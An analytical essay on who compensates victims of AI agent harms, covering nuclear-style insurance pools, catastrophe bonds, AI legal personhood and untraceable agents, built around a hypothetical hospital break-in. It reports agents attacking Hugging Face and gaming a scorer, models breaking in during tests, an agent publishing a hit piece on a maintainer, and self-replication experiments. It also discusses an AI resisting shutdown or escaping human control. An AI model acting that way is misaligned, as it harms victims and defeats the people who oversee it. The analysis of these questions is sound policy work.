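Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not fully cover the worst accidents. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now runs until the end of 2065. The Act combines compulsory insurance with a compensation pool, money that an industry jointly commits to pay victims when one member's insurance runs out. The table uses July 2025 figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

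| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Contributions after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $750 million |
| Losses above that | Nobody, unless Congress provides money | No set amount |

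The owner of each plant must buy the $500 million policy, and the average premium is about $1.5 million a year. One pool of American insurers issues all the policies. If an accident costs more than $500 million, every reactor owner has to contribute, however careful it has been. Owners pay these contributions only after an accident, so no $15 billion fund exists in advance, and the Act limits how much each owner has to pay in a single year.

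Liability is capped at the total of the three layers, which is more than $16 billion. Nobody owes the victims anything beyond that, even if the plant's owner is rich. Congress has committed to deciding whether further relief is necessary, but has not promised any particular sum.

The Act also makes the plant's cover pay on behalf of whoever is liable, even if victims sue someone other than the plant's owner, such as the company that built the reactor. Many other countries make the plant's operator the only party that victims can sue. If the American regulator declares an accident extraordinary, defendants can't defend themselves by arguing that they were careful, which makes their liability close to strict.

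The best evidence of how the Act works in practice comes from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The families got help quickly, but the accident is a poor guide to a larger disaster, because the $140 million then available from insurers was enough and the other plants did not have to contribute.

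Ordinary American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents. Those exclusions cause much less trouble than the new AI exclusions because the Price-Anderson Act provides other cover.

### Who is proposing AI insurance

Many of the people who want more AI insurance could profit from it. Cristian Trout, the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works for AIUC. The other 36 authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them necessarily endorse every claim. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends an idea Fathom developed, licensing independent organisations to check AI systems.

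Trout says the research behind Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, predated the job at AIUC and was not funded by the company. The job is still a reason to be careful with claims that insurance would make AI safer as well as compensate victims, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

### The nuclear rules rewritten for AI developers

Trout's version follows the nuclear rules most closely. A developer would be strictly liable for critical incidents, meaning those that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. It would be the only party liable to victims, its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

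The break-in at one hospital might qualify if the same model could easily have attacked many others. The developer or its insurer would then pay the full $20 million even if the logistics firm had been careless, which the Rhode Island bill would not require. But the firm would have less reason to restrict its agent's internet access, unless the developer made that a condition of using the model.

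*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm instead of encouraging carelessness. Insurers can lower risk by inspecting customers, charging safer ones less and paying for safety research. But they can compete for business by underpricing risk, or encourage customers to comply superficially and hide information. For the most advanced AI, Trout recommends making insurance compulsory only for catastrophic risks, banning pure captives (insurers that cover only the company that owns them) and encouraging a single specialist insurer. A single insurer could refuse to cover a careless developer without losing the business to a rival.

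Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and their AIUC colleague Rune Kvist, argues that a mutual owned by AI developers would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. A developer may be able to judge a rival's training methods better than an ordinary insurer could. In its summary of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the research institute GovAI lists a developer mutual, bonds, special liability rules and government support as possible ways to cover catastrophes.

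Under Friedman's proposal, if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, the other developers would cover the rest, with no need for an insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The proposal borrows from state insurance guaranty funds, in which surviving insurers pay the policyholders of a bankrupt one.

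Friedman calls this shared residual liability and accepts that it depends on effective liability law. If a court finds that the developer owes nothing, there is no unpaid debt to share. So in the hospital example, the arrangement would add nothing under English law if both companies had been careful. It would work much better alongside strict liability.

### Catastrophe bonds and federal money

Investors could also provide money by buying catastrophe bonds. They receive high interest but lose the sum they put up if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that AI developers issue such bonds. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money as collateral, so it would already be there when victims needed it. Developers with better safety ratings would pay lower interest.

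The article estimates that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year and want an annual return of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. At most, that would cover the losses from 25 hospitals. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion is a quarter of the loss from 1,000 hospitals.

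The contract also has to define what triggers payment. A court's award of damages is an accurate trigger, but victims may wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is quicker to check but might not correspond to actual harm. The contract could instead pay once AI losses across the industry pass a certain total, though each developer's own failures would then matter less. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that AI catastrophe bonds have not appeared because nobody has found a trigger that the market accepts.

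CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses beyond what private companies can cover. As under Price-Anderson, private insurance would pay first, then the whole industry, and then the public. CSIS cites a sketch from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. It recommends collecting data on AI incidents first, because Congress cannot set sensible amounts without knowing which losses occur.

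According to the same paper, an important difference from nuclear power is that a nuclear accident happens at a single reactor, whose location the regulator already knows, while a faulty AI model can cause losses in thousands of places, through companies that have no common regulator. Congress would have to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who certifies it.

Otherwise the victims could spend years in court over the definition, as the drug company Merck did after a 2017 cyberattack. Its insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the dispute over about $1.4 billion lasted until 2024. A definition based on the developer would also leave out agents that nobody can trace, so their victims would need a different fund.

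### What a pool would pay 1,000 hospitals

Suppose ten developers belong to a pool designed like the nuclear one. Each must carry a $500 million policy and contribute up to $1.5 billion if any member's model causes a loss above $500 million. An agent running on one member's model breaks into 1,000 hospitals, causing losses of $20 billion. That member is strictly liable.

| | Amount | Share of the loss |
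|---|---|---|
| The developer's insurance policy | $0.5 billion | 2.5 per cent |
| $1.5 billion from each of ten developers | $15 billion | 75 per cent |
| Unpaid | $4.5 billion | 22.5 per cent |
| Total | $20 billion | 100 per cent |

If the pool divided its $15.5 billion in proportion to the losses, each hospital would receive $9.3 million of its $12 million, and each hospital's patients would receive $6.2 million of their $8 million. They would recover the rest only if Congress or another government decided to pay. A 5 per cent surcharge, as in the nuclear scheme, would add $750 million and leave $3.75 billion unpaid.

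This is still much better than the $5 billion that 1,000 separate logistics firms could pay. In the small version, the developer's insurance alone would cover the $20 million, so compulsory insurance matters more than the pool for accidents of that size.

### Ten developers instead of 95 reactors

The nuclear industry can divide a loss among many more reactors than the invented pool has members. If ten AI developers each contributed the $158 million that the nuclear scheme requires per reactor, the pool and the policy together would provide about $2.1 billion, roughly a tenth of the hospitals' and patients' losses. Each member of the invented pool must therefore contribute $1.5 billion. Anthropic settled a copyright case for the same amount, so the largest developers can probably pay it, but a smaller member might go bankrupt.

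The contributions could also fall due when developers are least able to pay them. After attacks on 1,000 hospitals, customers might stop using AI agents, governments might suspend similar models, and developers' share prices could collapse. According to AI Frontiers, a disaster would probably reduce the value of AI companies, which makes the bonds it proposes less attractive to investors. A serious reactor accident could likewise lead a government to close other reactors, but an electricity company can have non-nuclear power stations that still bring in income.

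Developers could pay into the pool in advance, though this would tie up money. Legislators could also widen the membership to include the largest operators and the cloud companies that run the models, since both groups profit from agents and can restrict what agents reach. Each member would then contribute less, but there would be more disputes about who had to join.

### Careful developers paying for careless ones

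In the example, nine developers pay $13.5 billion for a model they did not make. This looks unfair, and it could give the tenth developer less reason to be careful, because it knows its competitors will pay most of the bill. Friedman answers that a developer could be required to use up its own money before the others pay anything, that their payments could be loans it must repay, and that safer developers could owe smaller shares.

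The last answer depends on measuring safety properly. Computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure a developer's size, so a large company that tests its models thoroughly could owe more than a small one that hardly tests them. Independent safety ratings, like those proposed for the bonds, would be fairer if the raters could get the information they needed.

Friedman also argues that developers would watch one another more closely if they had to pay for one another's disasters. They might agree on safety practices, share tools for controlling AI systems and submit to outside audits. This is plausible because a $1.5 billion bill would give any company a strong interest in its rivals' conduct.

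But the developers would have to show competitors some of their most valuable secrets. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited how much even an independent evaluator could publish. An auditor who could inspect every member's records and report only the results would be more realistic than direct inspection by rivals. Cooperation on safety might also raise questions under competition law, and Friedman suggests an explicit exemption for it.

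### Whether the cap is a subsidy

The developer whose model attacked the hospitals may be able to pay more than its share. Suppose it has $6 billion besides its insurance, and the other nine developers each owe at most $1.5 billion. The table compares a cap like the nuclear one with Friedman's rule that the developer must use up its own money first.

| | The developer and its insurer pay | Other developers pay | Victims receive |
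|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | $6.5 billion | $0 | $6.5 billion |
| Pool with a cap of $15.5 billion | $2 billion | $13.5 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Developer uses up its own money first | $6.5 billion | $13.5 billion | $20 billion |

With these numbers, the cap saves the developer $4.5 billion at the victims' expense, which is effectively a subsidy. If the developer had only $1.5 billion besides its insurance, the cap would cost the victims nothing, because there would be no more money to collect.

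Supporters of a cap can reply that it is part of a bargain: companies accept liability without fault, and victims get paid more reliably. Insurers and investors also find a limited loss easier to price. But a limit on an insurance policy doesn't have to limit what the policyholder owes. Legislators could require $500 million of insurance and $1.5 billion of contributions and still hold the failing developer liable for the rest. They could let it keep operating while it repaid its debt, which would address Friedman's worry that bankruptcy might send its staff and models to a less scrupulous owner.

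A federal backstop can be a subsidy too, if companies get it for less than it is worth. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes this criticism of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government has shared insurers' losses from terrorism since 2002, and cites evidence that the law has encouraged risk-taking. Using industry money first reduces the problem, and charging developers a yearly fee for the federal layer would reduce it further.

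### Whether insurers make anyone safer

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would do much to make AI safer. In their research on cyber insurance, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding good security, and that the security requirements they did set were shallow and unevenly enforced. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

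CSIS blames the failure partly on missing information. Cyber insurers could not look inside their customers' systems, did not systematically pool incident data and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. CSIS recommends all three for AI from the start. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardised incident reports, so the sceptics and the supporters agree on this first step.

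Trout replies that a specialist covering a few developers for catastrophes would behave differently from insurers competing for thousands of ordinary customers. It could examine each developer closely, and one bad decision could bankrupt it. A mutual's members would also have their own money at risk. The argument is reasonable, but members might prefer lenient rules that suited all of them, so regulators would still need to set minimum standards.

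Any insurer would need much better access to the most advanced models than insurers have now. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate these models because releases were restricted and public tests were outdated. In the precaution example, the insurer would have to charge a developer that skipped the better training at least $3 million a year more, which it could not do without knowing how the developer had trained the model.

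## Making the AI agent itself a legal person that can owe money

Under all the rules described so far, a human or a company owes the victims, even if an insurer or an industry pool pays. Legislators could instead make the agent itself a legal person. The hospital could then sue the agent and collect damages from whatever the agent owned. Companies are a partial precedent, but an agent starts without the money that shareholders normally put into a company.

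### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to examine how victims of robots could get compensation. The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123 but did not change the law. Paragraph 59 listed options, most of which did not involve personhood. Makers or owners might have to insure their robots, as drivers insure their cars. A fund could back up the insurance, and makers, programmers, owners and users who paid into it could have limited liability in return. Each robot would have a number in a European register, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund and any limit on the fund's payments for property damage.

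The last item on the list was a special legal status for robots "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated ones could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The rest of the resolution was cautious. Paragraph 56 placed responsibility on humans, at least for the time being, and said a trainer's share of it should grow with the robot's ability to learn. Parliament also opposed limiting compensation for injuries merely because a non-human agent had caused them. Under that principle, the patients in the hospital example could claim their full $8 million, but compensation for the hospital's damaged property might be limited. The logistics firm's agent might not have qualified as a smart robot, because the proposed definition took account of a robot's physical form and the agent is only software.

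In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the European Commission opposing electronic personhood. They thought the idea rested on science fiction and an exaggerated view of what robots could do. They also argued that it fit no existing kind of legal person. Robots with the legal status of humans would have human rights, such as a right to pay, and robots with the legal status of companies would need humans to direct them.

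The letter's view of what machines can do is outdated. Its objection about human rights applies only to natural persons. Alexander and colleagues distinguish these, whose rights rest on facts about their nature, from fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates for its own purposes. A legislature could create a fictional person that owed damages and had no right to dignity or pay. The letter was right that companies have always had humans behind them, but this is a fact about existing company law and doesn't prevent legislators from creating something different.

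In October 2020 the European Parliament changed its mind and adopted a resolution that called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems instead.

### Where the agent's money would come from

An electronic person can pay only if somebody gives it money or lets it earn some. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) look to Roman law for a model and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. An agent could therefore be liable for its debts without having the right to vote and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

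A Roman slave owner could let an enslaved person manage a separate fund, the *peculium*, and do business with it. The fund legally belonged to the owner, and people who traded with the slave could generally claim from the owner only up to the fund's value. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", which would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do.

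The Roman fund mainly protected people who had chosen to do business with the slave. They could ask how much was in it and refuse to deal, but the hospital had no such choice. For wrongs against strangers, Roman law instead required the owner to pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. Handing over an AI agent would be almost worthless, because the hospital would receive only a copy of the program that had attacked it, and the developer could go on selling the same program to everyone else.

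Leibo and colleagues also compare agents to ships. In maritime law a claimant can sue the ship itself, and a court can order the ship sold if its owner does not pay. Alexander and colleagues reply that such a suit does not make the ship a person, but only lets a court deal with the property of an owner who is absent or unknown, as when the United States brought a case against 422 casks of wine in 1828. If they are right, legislators could let courts seize a fund attached to an agent without making the agent a person.

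Staking is a newer version of the same idea. Whoever registers an agent deposits money and forfeits it if the agent breaks the rules. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) goes further and proposes that agents hold cryptocurrency in their own wallets, earn fees, and pay for their electricity and computing. A contract between two agents would be a program that held the payment until the work was done. An agent without savings could stake its reputation, a public score based on its past work, and would lose part of that score if it defaulted.

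These arrangements protect an agent's customers much better than they protect strangers. A program can check whether an agent has finished a computation, but not how much a delayed operation has harmed a patient. Damage to the agent's reputation doesn't give the hospital money for repairs. Xu also concedes that nobody can fine an agent "in any meaningful way".

### A $2 million fund in the hospital example

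Suppose the developer had to deposit $2 million for the agent that breaks into the hospital, and the law made the agent liable for the damage. The losses are $20 million, so the victims would recover 10% of what they lost, with the hospital receiving $1.2 million of its $12 million and the patients $0.8 million of their $8 million. Under English law, they would get nothing if both companies were careful. They would get $5 million if the logistics firm were liable like an employer.

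What matters most to the victims is whether someone else owes the other $18 million.

| Who owes the rest | Victims receive | Per dollar of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2 million | 10 cents |
| The logistics firm, which has $5 million | $7 million | 35 cents |
| The developer, if it can pay | $20 million | 100 cents |

If the logistics firm had made the deposit out of its own $5 million, the firm and the fund together could still pay only $5 million.

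A bigger deposit would help, but it is an expensive way to cover a rare accident. Setting aside $20 million for each agent would cost $1 million a year if that money could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere. If the agent had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 million loss, an insurer that aimed to break even could cover it for $20,000 a year. The firm or the developer could hold the policy, so the agent would not need to be a legal person.

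In the large version, how much the victims recover depends on what counts as one agent. If each of the 1,000 copies is a separate person with its own $2 million, the victims get $2 billion of their $20 billion. If the law treats all the copies as one person because they run on the same model, the victims share $2 million, or $2,000 for each hospital and its patients.

### Companies run by AI

An agent may not need a new legal status if it can run a company, because a company is already a legal person. In the 2010s the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law might allow this. A founder would set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must follow a program's decisions, and then leave. The company would keep owning property and making contracts with no human member. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but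 a founder might try to avoid this by having two such companies own each other. Arbel and colleagues propose a special kind of company for AI agents.

The hospital can collect from an AI-run company only what the company has in the bank. If that is $2 million, the victims again get ten cents per dollar. Any shareholders normally owe nothing more and can keep the profits the company paid them before the break-in. Courts sometimes make owners pay when they have abused the company form, but victims usually find that hard to prove.

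An Ohio bill, House Bill 469, would restrict these arrangements. According to its official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the bill would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. It would also let victims recover damages from a parent company that deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money to pay them, used a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or directly controlled decisions about the AI's risks while using layers of companies to shield itself.

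The rule on money requires proof that the parent meant to evade its responsibilities. A parent could argue that it honestly thought $2 million was enough. Compulsory insurance would avoid that argument, because a court would only have to check whether the subsidiary had a policy.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want AI systems to own property mainly to prevent a catastrophic conflict between humans and AI; compensation is a side issue. They have in mind future systems that are roughly as capable as humans, have goals that conflict with ours, and can anticipate what people will do. Their argument does not depend on whether such systems are conscious.

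An AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer will want to replace it. The AI cannot achieve its goals if it is switched off or reprogrammed, so it has a reason to resist. Each side then has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. Higher numbers represent better outcomes.

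| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace gives the two sides the most in total, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the humans are peaceful, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

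Threatening the AI with fines or punishment would not change the result, because it already expects people to switch it off. A bare right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. Humans would often gain by violating that right, especially if they expected the AI to become more powerful, so the AI would have little reason to trust it. Nor could the two sides rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

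Salib and Goldstein think small trades could work, such as an AI inventing a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. If the AI could sue over a broken contract, both sides could rely on such deals. It would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue people who damaged it or its property. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a successful surprise attack, and the trading can continue.

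An AI with property and customers would have something to lose, so the law could impose duties on it directly. A court could fine it or bar it from some kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein suggest requiring AIs to record how they use computing power and forbidding them to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They think ordinary damages would often be too low, because an AI that takes a step towards escaping human control may not harm anybody at the time. They would instead base the penalty on how useful the violation was to the AI.

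### Where the trading model is fragile

The calculation treats later trades as worth as much to an AI as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting later trades would generally just mean more trades were needed for trading to be worth more than attacking. That is true only if the discount is less than 0.06 per cent per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and the AI does better by attacking.

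A 1-in-1,000 chance that the developer will replace the AI before the next trade has the same effect as a 0.1 per cent discount. These numbers are illustrative, and more valuable trades would make peace easier. Still, an AI that expects to be replaced soon has much less reason to keep the peace, and developers replace their models often.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge other weak points. Even when an AI would gain more from trade than from war, it should still attack first if it expects humans to attack, so the rights work only if both sides trust them. Humans also need something to sell. An AI that had become better than people at everything might keep hiring them because its own time would be worth more elsewhere, just as a surgeon who types quickly may still employ a typist. But an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no effort or losses and needed nothing from us would have no reason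 to trade.

### An agent that does not care about its money

The agent in the hospital example is a much simpler system. Suppose it has a $2 million account, its only aim is to cut the firm's computing bill, and the break-in would save the firm $1 million. If the agent gives a dollar in its account the same weight as a dollar off the bill, it will break in unless it estimates the chance of losing the account at more than 50 per cent. If it gives the account no weight, no fine will deter it.

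Salib and Goldstein can reply that almost any goal requires resources, so an AI that plans ahead will value them whatever its goal. This is persuasive for a system that runs for years and buys its own computing power, but much less so for an agent that a firm starts for one job and then deletes, because that agent cannot spend savings after the job ends.

Deterring the agent also conflicts with paying its victims. An agent that can spend its money has a reason to avoid losing it, but the money may be gone by the time the victims sue. Holding the money in a locked deposit would preserve it for them, but wouldn't deter the agent, which would lose nothing it could have used. A system meant to do both would need a deposit for victims and separate earnings the agent can spend.

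The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the idea that agents with nothing to lose are dangerous, since some of those agents had already given up on passing their test. But money would probably have meant little to them. Fear of disqualification also made behaviour worse, because it drove agents to try to fool the scorer. An agent afraid of losing its property might similarly try to hide the evidence. The records that Salib and Goldstein would require might prevent this, if regulators could verify them.

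### A shield for the developer

If the agent owes the debt, the people behind it may not have to pay. A developer that could limit its losses to the agent's $2 million would have little reason to buy the $3 million precaution from the Rhode Island comparison. The precaution would save the developer an average of only $0.4 million a year, compared with $4 million if the developer also owed the remaining $18 million.

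Supporters of personhood can answer that the agent's liability need not replace anyone else's. Leibo and colleagues would still let courts pursue an agent's operator where they can find one. The agent would then no longer shield others from liability, but there would also be much less reason to make it a person. If the developer owes the full $20 million and can pay, the hospital gains nothing by suing the agent too. Courts could also attribute the agent's conduct to its operator, as Gervais and Nay propose, without giving the agent any rights.

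The fund helps victims most when both companies were careful and the law would otherwise leave the victims with nothing. But a legislature willing to make even a careful developer pay $2 million into a fund has already accepted a small amount of strict liability. It would be simpler to make the developer strictly liable and decide openly whether to cap the amount.

### Copies that leave their debts behind

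Business owners sometimes abandon a company that is in debt and start a new one, called a phoenix company. An agent could do this much faster by copying itself and getting new credentials, leaving its debts with the old identity. Leibo and colleagues want to make it harder to abandon an identity. A register could record which agent created which, and new agents from an operator with a bad record could start on probation. The few companies that supply the underlying models could refuse to serve an agent without a valid registration.

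They also describe a system in which other agents share the penalty. An agent could register only if it had a supervisor, and if the agent caused harm, the supervisor might lose some of its capacity or face extra monitoring. This would give supervisors a reason to pay attention, but it could also give them a reason to help conceal what had happened, as employees sometimes do when a whole department will suffer for one person's mistake.

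A deposit for each registered copy is probably a better safeguard, since an agent that had to put up another $2 million could not replace itself for free. The deposit would not stop an agent running on a downloaded model, which needs no supplier's permission and could do business with people who ignored the register. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight. Copies could quickly outnumber humans and work together, and they might then gain more from attacking humans than from trading with them.

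The hospital is better off with the logistics firm or the developer as its debtor than with the AI agent. Each has an address, accounts and customers, and neither can quickly copy itself as the agent can.

### Whether punishing an agent achieves anything

Xu points out that nobody can imprison an agent or shame it into behaving. Leibo and colleagues reply that some purposes of penalties do not depend on what the agent feels. Shutting down a faulty agent protects other hospitals whether or not the agent minds. A penalty can also correct the agent's behaviour through feedback, as training does.

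Neither of these purposes requires the agent to be a legal person. A developer can withdraw or retrain its model, and a court can order the developer to do so. Deterring other agents is harder, because they would have to learn about the penalty and care about avoiding it themselves.

Some of the patients might also be glad to see a court find the agent responsible and penalize it, which would help with what Danaher calls the retribution gap. But if the developer had skipped an important test, a verdict against the agent would let the people really at fault escape blame. The company might much prefer that to an inquiry into its own decisions, and the agent would have no reputation or career to defend.

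### States that refuse personhood

Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. *Idaho Legislation* reproduces the text, which denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also denies personhood to land, weather and plants.

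Some bills that deny AI legal personhood were aimed mainly at something else. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes a Washington state bill that followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. Its sponsor was objecting to what he called an anti-development agenda, and AI was one of 11 excluded categories in a list the bill copied from Utah.

Other legislators did have AI in mind. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that the sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer and wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. In late June, bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability also rejects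 AI personhood.

Banning AI personhood does not make anyone else liable. Idaho's section does not specify who must pay instead, so the hospital would have to rely on ordinary liability law. The section also leaves companies as legal persons and does not mention who may run them, so it may not prevent an AI from running a company.

Ohio's HB 469 would make an AI system's user or owner responsible for any harm the system caused, whether people used it as intended or misused it. Developers would be liable for harm from defects, and could not reduce their liability just by calling a system "aligned". In the hospital example, the logistics firm would owe $20 million but could pay only $5 million. In Strohacker's summary, an owner includes a company that "creates" an AI system, so the victims could argue that the developer owed the remaining $15 million. The developer would reply that the bill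 has a separate rule for developers that requires a defect or negligence.

The bill would also bar AI systems from owning property, which would rule out Salib and Goldstein's plan. A compulsory deposit would still be possible, because the developer or the firm could own the money.

Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review and runs The Harder Problem, thinks these laws settle the question too early. None of them has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review, and none distinguishes current AI from future systems. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. Rost suggests that a ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, and could require them to reconsider it if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially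 changed. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June.

Rost goes too far in calling the ban permanent, because a later legislature can repeal it. Legislators tend to leave old laws alone, though, so an expiry date would be useful. Whether an AI has experiences has little to do with whether it should be able to owe money. Companies can owe money even though they feel nothing, and a conscious AI might have no money to pay what it owed. A state might want to reconsider its ban even if AI never becomes conscious, for example if agents started to earn and save substantial sums. Until then, the hospital and its patients lose little from a ban on personhood, as long as the law makes someone who can pay liable.

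## Harm by agents whose owner cannot be found

A rule that makes someone liable does not help victims who cannot find that person. An operator may die or close down while its agent keeps running. An agent may copy itself onto strangers' computers, or somebody may set it up to act for no one. Suppose the agent in the hospital example ran on a server rented under a false name, and nobody can connect it to the logistics firm. The hospital and its patients have lost $20 million, but they have no operator to sue and may not know which company developed the model. A compensation fund could pay them, as existing funds do for victims of hit-and-run drivers and oil spills.

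### Hidden owners and runaway copies

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, free software for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the project, rejected the code, and the agent published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. When The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent was still active and nobody had claimed responsibility.

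The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's account, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the operator as saying that the agent's job was to fix bugs in scientific software and that nobody told it to attack Shambaugh. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. The agent ran for six days after publishing the article.

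A court might have been able to identify this agent's owner. American claimants can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order internet companies to hand over account records. Shambaugh had found clues to the owner's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. A hospital that had lost $12 million would probably pursue such clues.

Companies can also be slow to discover what their own agents have done. Hugging Face waited a week to learn who had attacked it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins by its models, but the search missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth break-in, from January.

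Agents that nobody controls are still mostly a forecast. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested whether models could copy themselves to another computer and run there. The stronger models managed the whole process in simplified tests. In one set of trials, described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a network in four out of five attempts, though the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy.

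Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. Copies might then spread across cheap devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes, doubling every few days, with no central way to switch them off. Real devices may be harder to break into than the test machines, but the forecast date is close enough for legislators to prepare.

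Leibo and colleagues imagine an ownerless agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner's death. There is less evidence for this kind of agent, and none of the incidents above involved one. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, says untraceable ownership is not yet a significant problem because owners usually identify themselves to collect their profits.

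### Registration and credentials that expire

Blycha and colleagues propose a system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, that would keep a responsible person attached to every registered agent. An operator would register the agent under the name of an identified person or company. The agent would carry a digital credential recording who had authorised it and what it was allowed to do. Other organisations' software would check the credential before dealing with the agent, and refuse if the credential had expired or the operator had cancelled it. Cancelling an agent's credential would also cancel the credentials of any agents it had created under that credential.

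Credentials that expire are useful when an operator disappears without cancelling anything. If they lasted 30 days and only the responsible person could renew them, an abandoned agent could keep renting servers and taking payments from participating companies for at most 30 days.

The public register would not contain names, but the registrar would know them and disclose them when the law required it. That would help the hospital find the logistics firm, but not collect anything from it if the firm had closed and had no money left. Blycha and colleagues also describe a proposal by the law professor Kevin Werbach that would add a bond at the highest level of registration, so at least some money would be available for compensation.

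The architecture is still largely a design. Its creators have not yet written the detailed specification for presenting credentials, and they leave its effect on liability to third parties for later work. They also concede that it cannot stop anyone from copying an openly available model onto unregistered hardware. Such a copy would have trouble buying anything from companies that check credentials, but it would not need a credential to break into a hospital's computer systems.

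Voluntary registration would leave even more agents outside the system. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents may present false credentials, money launderers prefer anonymity, and honest businesses may not want the cost and delay of checking registration. Legislators would cover more agents by requiring cloud and payment companies to check, because most agents need servers or money, though this would still miss agents running on hijacked devices.

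### Who should own an agent that nobody claims

Fagan would give untraceable agents new owners by adapting two old rules of property law. Under accession, a new thing belongs to whoever owns something closely connected with it, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Under first possession, an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes control of it first, as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it.

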